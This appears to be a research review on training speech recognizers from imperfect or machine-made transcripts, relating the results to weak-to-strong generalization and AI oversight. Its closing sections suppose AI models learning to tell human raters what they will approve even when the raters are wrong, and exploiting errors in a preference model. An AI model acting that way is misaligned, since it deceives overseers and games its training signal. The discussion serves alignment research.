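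Gao and colleagues trained both kinds of transducer on 100 hours of LibriSpeech with random mixtures of errors in the transcripts. The table shows WER on clean recordings.

| Errors added to the transcripts | Ordinary transducer | Weakly Supervised Transducer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 27.1% | 10.2% |
| 70% | Training failed | 19.1% |

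The gain was smaller on real data, which consisted of 10,000 hours of company recordings with an estimated transcript error rate of 10%, based on a manual check of 400 utterances. On a varied test set, WER fell from 22.65% to 21.71%, a relative improvement of 4%, compared with 7% for the same rate of artificial errors. Real transcribers probably make more systematic errors, and once the network has learned to predict such an error, it no longer bypasses it.

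### Asking a language model to correct the labels

A separate language model can also repair the labels before training. The corrector may see only the text or also hear the recording.

In *LESS*, Ding and Qian (2025) fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on 180 hours of Mandarin with gold transcripts, then used it to label 1,590 hours of YouTube audio. A language model corrected the labels using only the text, and Ding and Qian kept those with a WER of at most 10% between the original and corrected versions. On recordings of meetings, the starting model had a WER of 17.7%. One round of training reduced this to 15.9% with uncorrected labels and 15.0% with corrected and filtered ones.

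Without the filter, correction mostly didn't help. When two language models simply corrected the text, the WERs were 16.2% and 16.9%, both worse than with no correction. The better of the two reached 15.8% when the prompt also asked it to calculate how much of the text it had changed, although its calculations were often wrong. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using the language model to find doubtful labels. Training on the original labels of the same selected clips would show how much the corrections add, but Ding and Qian don't report this. Two more rounds lowered WER to 13.9%, again without a comparison using uncorrected labels.

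A corrector without access to the audio can't tell an unusual word from a mistake. *ReHear* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrector both the recording and the recognizer's transcript, and fine-tunes it on recordings with gold transcripts to teach it the recognizer's typical mistakes. The corrector then corrects the pseudo-labels for other recordings, and Whisper large-v3 is trained on the gold transcripts and the corrected labels. The table shows WER on Earnings-21, a collection of company earnings calls with about 11 hours of gold-transcribed training audio and 19 hours without transcripts.

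| Training | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 8.98% |
| Gold transcripts only | 6.76% |
| Plain pseudo-labels | 8.02% |
| Pseudo-labels filtered by rules | 7.59% |
| Pseudo-labels corrected from text alone | 7.74% |
| Pseudo-labels corrected from text and audio | 6.34% |

Only the corrector with access to the audio improved on training with gold transcripts alone. On meetings, plain pseudo-labels did even more damage, raising WER from 9.7% with gold transcripts alone to 16.5%. Corrected pseudo-labels lowered it to 9.5%, but that improvement over gold transcripts alone is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Liu and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first round and that WER stopped improving after about two rounds. The finished recognizer doesn't need the corrector, so it runs as fast as before.

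### Subtracting the error from the weights

If a teacher makes similar mistakes in different settings, a developer can measure their effect on a student where gold transcripts exist and remove it elsewhere. Lin and colleagues call their version of this idea Pseudo2Real. They divided ten African accents of English into two groups of five. For one group, they trained one copy of a Whisper model on gold transcripts and another on pseudo-labels. The difference between the two sets of weights represents what the pseudo-labels taught wrongly or failed to teach. They then added a fraction λ of this difference to a model trained on pseudo-labels for the other group:

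corrected weights = target weights + λ (gold-trained weights − pseudo-label-trained weights).

They also repeated this with the groups swapped. In one example, the original Tiny model correctly wrote "survives", but after training on labels in which the teacher had written "as a vif" for "survived", it wrote "is a vice". After the correction, it wrote "survives" again.

Average WER fell from 89.3% to 57.7% for Whisper Tiny, and from 47.2% to 45.0% for Whisper Small. More than four fifths of Tiny's gain came from the four accents on which its WER had been above 100%. Rates that high require many inserted words, so the correction may have mainly stopped the model from producing extra words. The correction lowered Small's WER on most accents but raised it from 58.2% to 78.0% on Hausa-accented speech. When Whisper Large generated the labels for Small, the average WER over five accents hardly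 changed.

The correction worked best when its scale, λ, was around 0.2 to 0.3, and larger values quickly made the model worse. Lin and colleagues chose λ using the accents with gold transcripts, and caution that the method fails if the teacher makes different mistakes on the new accents.

### On-policy distillation

GRPO gives a single score to a whole transcript. On-policy distillation also starts from the student's own transcripts, but the teacher gives feedback on every token. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Ark-ASR, a 600-million-parameter recognizer, in *Data-Efficient On-Policy Distillation for Automatic Speech Recognition*. The student first transcribes a recording. The teacher, a Qwen recognizer, then receives the same audio and the student's transcript, and calculates how likely each token is to come next at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities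 towards the teacher's for the tokens that either model ranks highly.

In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's transcripts, so it is never shown how to continue after its own mistakes. In this method, the teacher guides the student at those points. The table reports character error rate (CER) for Mandarin and word error rate (WER) for English.

| Model | Mandarin, read speech | Mandarin, meetings | English, noisy audiobooks |
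|---|---|---|---|
| Ark-ASR before distillation | 3.48% | 10.22% | 7.17% |
| After on-policy distillation | 3.00% | 7.18% | 5.50% |
| After training on teacher transcripts, then on-policy distillation | 1.95% | 5.92% | 4.56% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.07% | 5.57% | 5.05% |
| Qwen3-ASR, 1.7 billion parameters | 1.50% | 4.69% | 4.05% |

The best version of the student first trained on 2,000 hours of teacher-written transcripts. The researchers think this made the student similar enough to the teacher for the teacher's feedback to be useful, but they don't report how well the student did after this step alone. The best version still did worse than the larger Qwen3-ASR on every test.

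On-policy distillation corrects the student's own mistakes but offers little protection against the teacher's. If the teacher wrongly gives "fairy" the highest probability, training makes the student more likely to output "fairy", even when the student had correctly written "ferry". On-policy distillation has no group average to cancel this error. Training on the student's own transcripts is therefore not enough to prevent copying. GRPO's resistance to wrong labels also depends on comparing those transcripts with one another.

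Developers can combine reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba trained its recognizer with GRPO, using 1 minus the word error rate as the main reward and a penalty for hallucinated text. It then used on-policy distillation to combine the skills of several specialized teachers in one model.

### Which methods still need gold transcripts?

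Only the Weakly Supervised Transducer learned entirely from imperfect transcripts. The other methods started with more reliable text or with speech that someone had already transcribed.

| Method | Transcripts it started from |
|---|---|
| GRPO on pseudo-labels | 960 hours of gold-transcribed audiobooks for the first student, none from the new domain |
| Weakly Supervised Transducer | No gold transcripts |
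| Text-only correction (LESS) | 180 hours of gold transcripts for the first recognizer |
| Correction with audio (ReHear) | 11 to 22 hours of gold transcripts from the same kind of recordings |
| Pseudo2Real | Gold transcripts for other accents |
| On-policy distillation (Ark-ASR) | 100,000 hours of transcribed speech for the first student |

GRPO still depended slightly on gold transcripts from the new domain, because Kumar and colleagues took their training settings from the synthetic-speech study, which had used the same bank calls and their correct transcripts. A company with no transcripts would have to assume that these settings also suit its own recordings.

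## What does speech add to the evidence on weak-to-strong generalization?

Research on weak-to-strong generalization began with text, chess and images, and little of it has dealt with speech. Speech researchers had been training student models on imperfect labels for much longer, but they mostly wanted better recognizers, so they also used any other available method to improve the students.

### The experiments of 2023

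Burns and colleagues paired supervisors and students from a series of language models related to GPT-4. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, each reduced to a choice between two answers, students closed more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often closed over half.

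On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst on reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap there, although this task is the closest of the three to supervising an AI assistant.

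Burns and colleagues could often improve these figures. For the language tasks, they changed the loss to

L = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own best guess),

where CE is the cross-entropy and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. The second term strengthens the student's own answer even when the supervisor disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method relies on knowing roughly how common each answer is, which is practical with two possible answers but not with transcripts.

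An experiment with images avoids the problem that similar tasks might have appeared in the language models' pretraining. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labeled photographs to train two newer networks, the students, which had been pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly, the smaller student 60.7% and the larger student 64.2%. The smaller student's PGR was 58%. The larger student's PGR was lower, at 42%, because it had more room for improvement.

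Burns and colleagues also tested different kinds of label error. When they flipped labels at random, a student could be far more accurate than its labels. It gained little when the errors were easy to imitate because they came from a model that used a subset of the student's own features. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, and the average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Likewise, a speech model can more easily outperform transcripts with scattered errors than transcripts with systematic ones.

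Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors in the main experiments, although a more capable student could in principle copy more. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting another model's mistakes when fine-tuning data is limited.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In these experiments, the supervisors labeled the same kind of data they had been trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. The student trained on those labels did worse than AlexNet on 11 of 19 types of distortion.

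They then tried three collections in which the images change for natural reasons. The table shows accuracy, with ordinary photographs for comparison. The fourth column gives the accuracy of a student that learned from three supervisors by a method called RAVEN.

| Images | Supervisor | Student | Student with RAVEN | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no change | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
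| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

Ordinary students closed an average of 1.8% of the gap on the three changed collections, while RAVEN's students closed 16%. RAVEN starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, much like the agreement filters in speech, and then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without access to any correct labels.

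Ordinary students still beat their supervisors on some of the unfamiliar data: product reviews by new reviewers, medical questions from another country's exams, and two sets of preference data. But these students had more training examples than those in the corresponding tests without unfamiliar data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unfamiliar data.

Speech teachers often work on unfamiliar recordings too, as Whisper did when it labeled the bank calls.

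Results on familiar data have improved a great deal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that two people at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then took five days to find methods that reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so correct labels guided their search even though no student trained on them. One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, brought no clear gain when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

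### Which speech results count?

In a strict example of weak-to-strong generalization, a student that is more capable than its supervisor learns from the supervisor's labels without other help and then outperforms it. The table sorts the main speech cases by these conditions, with student size measured by number of parameters.

| Case | Student compared with supervisor | Gold transcripts used | Language model improved the labels | Student beat its source |
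|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, trained on web captions | No single supervisor | None known | No | Probably, but nobody measured the captions |
| One round of self-training on audiobooks | Same design | 100 hours | Yes | Yes |
| slimIPL | Same design | 10 or 100 hours | No | Yes |
| Noisy student training with 60,000 unlabeled hours | Larger | 960 hours | Yes | Yes, compared with the first model |
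| Google voice search | Smaller | Many, to train the teacher | None reported | No |
| Whisper large-v3, mostly labeled by large-v2 | Same size | None known | No | Yes |
| Distil-Whisper | Smaller | To filter the labels | No | On some recordings |
| Arabic distillation | Smaller | To filter the labels | No | Yes, on average |
| NVIDIA's Canary, mostly labeled by Whisper | Smaller | Many, in the 227,000 hours with human labels | Mainly punctuation and capitals | Yes, after fine-tuning |
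| European transducers labeled by Whisper Tiny | Larger | None reported | No | Yes |
| Bank calls labeled by Whisper Tiny, ordinary training | Larger | 960 hours of audiobooks | No | No |
| Bank calls labeled by Whisper Tiny, GRPO | Larger | 960 hours of audiobooks | No | Yes |

Only four of the twelve students were larger than their supervisors, and one of those had 960 hours of gold transcripts and labels made with the help of a language model. The European transducers come closest to meeting all the conditions. Their average word error rate (WER) was 29.1%, compared with 39.8% for their teacher.

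No gold-trained transducer is available to calculate their PGR, but the same transducers reached a 12.0% error rate when trained on labels from a much better Whisper model. With 12.0% as the ceiling, the PGR is (39.8 − 29.1) / (39.8 − 12.0), or 38%. Training on gold transcripts would probably have given a lower error rate, and therefore a lower PGR. The teacher's error rates also come from an earlier release of the test recordings, and simple rules had removed the teacher's worst labels.

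These transducers started from random weights, so they had no existing ability for the labels to draw out. They must have improved on their teacher by averaging out its scattered errors and concentrating on one language. They meet most of the formal conditions for weak-to-strong generalization, but they don't test Burns and colleagues' hope that weak labels can draw out abilities a strong model already has.

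The bank-call student tests that idea better because it had a pretrained audio encoder and a pretrained language model. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the student did worse than Tiny's labels after ordinary training on them, and did better than the labels only with GRPO. Burns and colleagues had found gains with ordinary training in almost every setting they tried.

Before it was trained on any bank calls, this student was far less accurate than the labels it later improved on. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses the same puzzle in language tasks, where a student with 60% accuracy might learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%. The paper attributes this to the two models having learned different things. That fits the bank calls, where the student seldom made the same mistakes as its teacher.

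Whether a student outperforms its training labels is only one of several possible tests of weak-to-strong generalization. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a class of simple models, a student can pass this test without outperforming the best single supervisor or matching a student trained on correct labels.

### What is different about transcription

Burns and colleagues' language tasks had two possible answers. If the supervisor and the student both choose the wrong one, nobody can tell whether the student copied the mistake or made it independently. A recognizer chooses among thousands of words, so a shared error is much stronger evidence of copying, and researchers could trace individual wrong words from the bank-call labels into the students' output. Some shared errors may still be independent, because some words are easy for any recognizer to mishear.

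Unlike a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, a faulty transcript also contains many correct words that a model can learn from. Speech models trained on faulty transcripts may therefore look better at tolerating errors than they would be on yes-or-no questions.

The recording gives the student evidence that doesn't depend on the label. If a pseudo-label has "fairy" where the speaker said "ferry", the sound of "ferry" is still in the audio, and a student that has learned that sound from other recordings can recognize it. A science question usually doesn't contain its answer, so the student has to know the answer from pretraining. Checking code is more like transcription, because the code and the system it runs on determine what a program does. Predicting which answer a person will prefer is less like transcription, and it had the lowest PGR of the tasks in 2023. One task of each type isn't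 enough to establish a pattern.

The recording helps only when it contains usable sound, and without usable sound a decoder may hallucinate. The two-answer tasks couldn't reveal this danger because the student could only choose between the two answers. Burns and colleagues left complicated generative tasks to future work, and hallucinated transcripts suggest that a capable student may fail on such tasks in ways it didn't learn from its supervisor's labels.

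### Labels for sounds

In audio tagging, which identifies sounds such as music or a barking dog, machine labels can be better than the original ones. The largest public collection, AudioSet, lists the sounds in each ten-second clip but not when they occur, and it often misses some. In *Pseudo Strong Labels for Large Scale Weakly Supervised Audio Tagging*, Dinkel, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on 5,244 hours of these clips, then used it to label shorter pieces with a probability for each of 527 sounds.

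They trained students of the same design on a 58-hour subset. The scores are mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a model ranks recordings that contain a sound above those that don't.

| Labels for the 58 hours | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, for ten-second clips | 17.7 |
| Machine, for ten-second clips | 31.1 |
| Machine, for five-second pieces | 34.1 |
| Machine, for two-second pieces | 35.5 |

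Mixing the original labels back in lowered the score for two-second pieces to 28.1. The teacher was trained without labels marking when a sound occurred, but it had evidently learned enough about each sound to locate it within a clip.

The students didn't beat their teacher, which scored 40.5 after training on about 90 times as much audio. Much of their gain must come from what the teacher learned from that audio. A student trained on machine labels for the whole collection scored 40.3, so the better labels no longer gave it an advantage.

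Dinkel and colleagues suspect that errors in AudioSet's test labels hid a real improvement. They froze both networks and trained only a new final layer for each on four other test collections, some with more careful labels. The student did better on all four, by 0.9 to 9.8 points. However, they trained the teacher's new layer on ten-second pieces and the student's on two-second pieces, so the networks may not explain the whole difference.

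### A teacher with more information

Most theories attribute a student's success to differences in how it and its teacher are built or trained. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger or different regularization, and earlier stopping. Speech researchers often also give the two models different inputs, so that the teacher receives clean audio and the student receives a distorted copy.

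*Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) extends this with USR 2.0, a model that transcribes speech from sound, lip movements or both. On recordings without transcripts, the teacher transcribes the complete sound and video, and the student learns to produce the same transcript from sound, video or both, with parts masked. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and the student also trains on gold transcripts.

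With about 2,500 hours of untranscribed recordings, the largest version reached a word error rate of 17.6% from lip movements alone, 0.9% from sound and 0.8% from both on a standard test. When the student gets only the video, its labels come from a model that also had the audio. The supervisor is therefore better at the task, which is the reverse of weak-to-strong generalization, but its advantage comes from extra information rather than a more powerful network. A human supervisor could sometimes have the same kind of advantage, for instance by running a program before labeling it when the AI has to judge the code without running it.

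USR 2.0 also addresses a way the earlier version, USR, reinforced its own errors. On long or noisy recordings, USR's decoder could make a mistake that led to others. The student learned from these transcripts, and the moving average passed the errors back to the teacher. In USR 2.0, the network also has a CTC output, which handles such recordings better. For about half of the training steps, the teacher's decoder receives the words from this output instead of its own earlier words. This keeps the decoder closer to the audio and nearly halves the training time.

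### Do the results apply to overseeing AI?

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests that a pretrained model might correct errors in human feedback because the intended behavior is a simpler explanation of the feedback than the intended behavior plus all the errors. It cites weak-to-strong generalization as support.

The bank-call student trained with GRPO and the Maltese recognizer both improved greatly despite very inaccurate labels, which further supports weak-to-strong generalization. Many recognizers also start with an encoder trained on audio without any text, so the labels can elicit an ability that the encoder's training data did not demonstrate, as in the experiment with AlexNet.

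But the case for applying these results to AI oversight is weak, mainly because people can check transcripts. Researchers used gold transcripts to help train the Maltese recognizer and, in other projects, to set filter thresholds or decide when to stop training. Such help can matter a lot. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues gained 15 percentage points of PGR by stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked. They called this cheating, because a supervisor who can't judge the answers wouldn't know when to stop.

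Such a supervisor may not be able to tell whether the training helped. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same, so no one could tell them apart without correct answers. The student does worse than its supervisor in one (a squared error of 4.25 against 3.25) and better in the other (8.25 against 11.25). A limited number of correct labels can resolve the question.

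Those labels are easy to get for speech. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* gives the price of high-quality transcription as $150 or more per hour, so a company could check a recognizer on six and a half hours of calls for about $1,000. Correct labels may not be available at all for judgments that no person can make reliably. The model's own confidence isn't a safe substitute. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor, whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy, will be badly calibrated too.

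Human misjudgments may also be easier to learn than a recognizer's mishearings. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a model could learn to give the answer a human rater would approve, even when the rater is wrong. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), recent theoretical work has found that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes those mistakes correctable.

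Most student speech models have not been trained to predict their teacher's mistakes, so pseudo-label experiments provide little evidence about this danger. Whisper's web captions are a closer match because people wrote many of them, and Whisper learned some of the captioners' habits, such as naming the speakers.

Finally, ordinary transcription doesn't test whether a model trained on weak labels would hold up when another AI is trained against it. When developers train an AI against a model of human preferences, the AI can learn to produce answers that exploit that model's errors. Burns and colleagues tested how accurately their student models predicted preferences but left it to future work to find out whether these predictions would hold up under such training. A speaker on a bank call isn't trying to cause transcription errors, so the question would remain even if a recognizer corrected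 every mistake in its labels.
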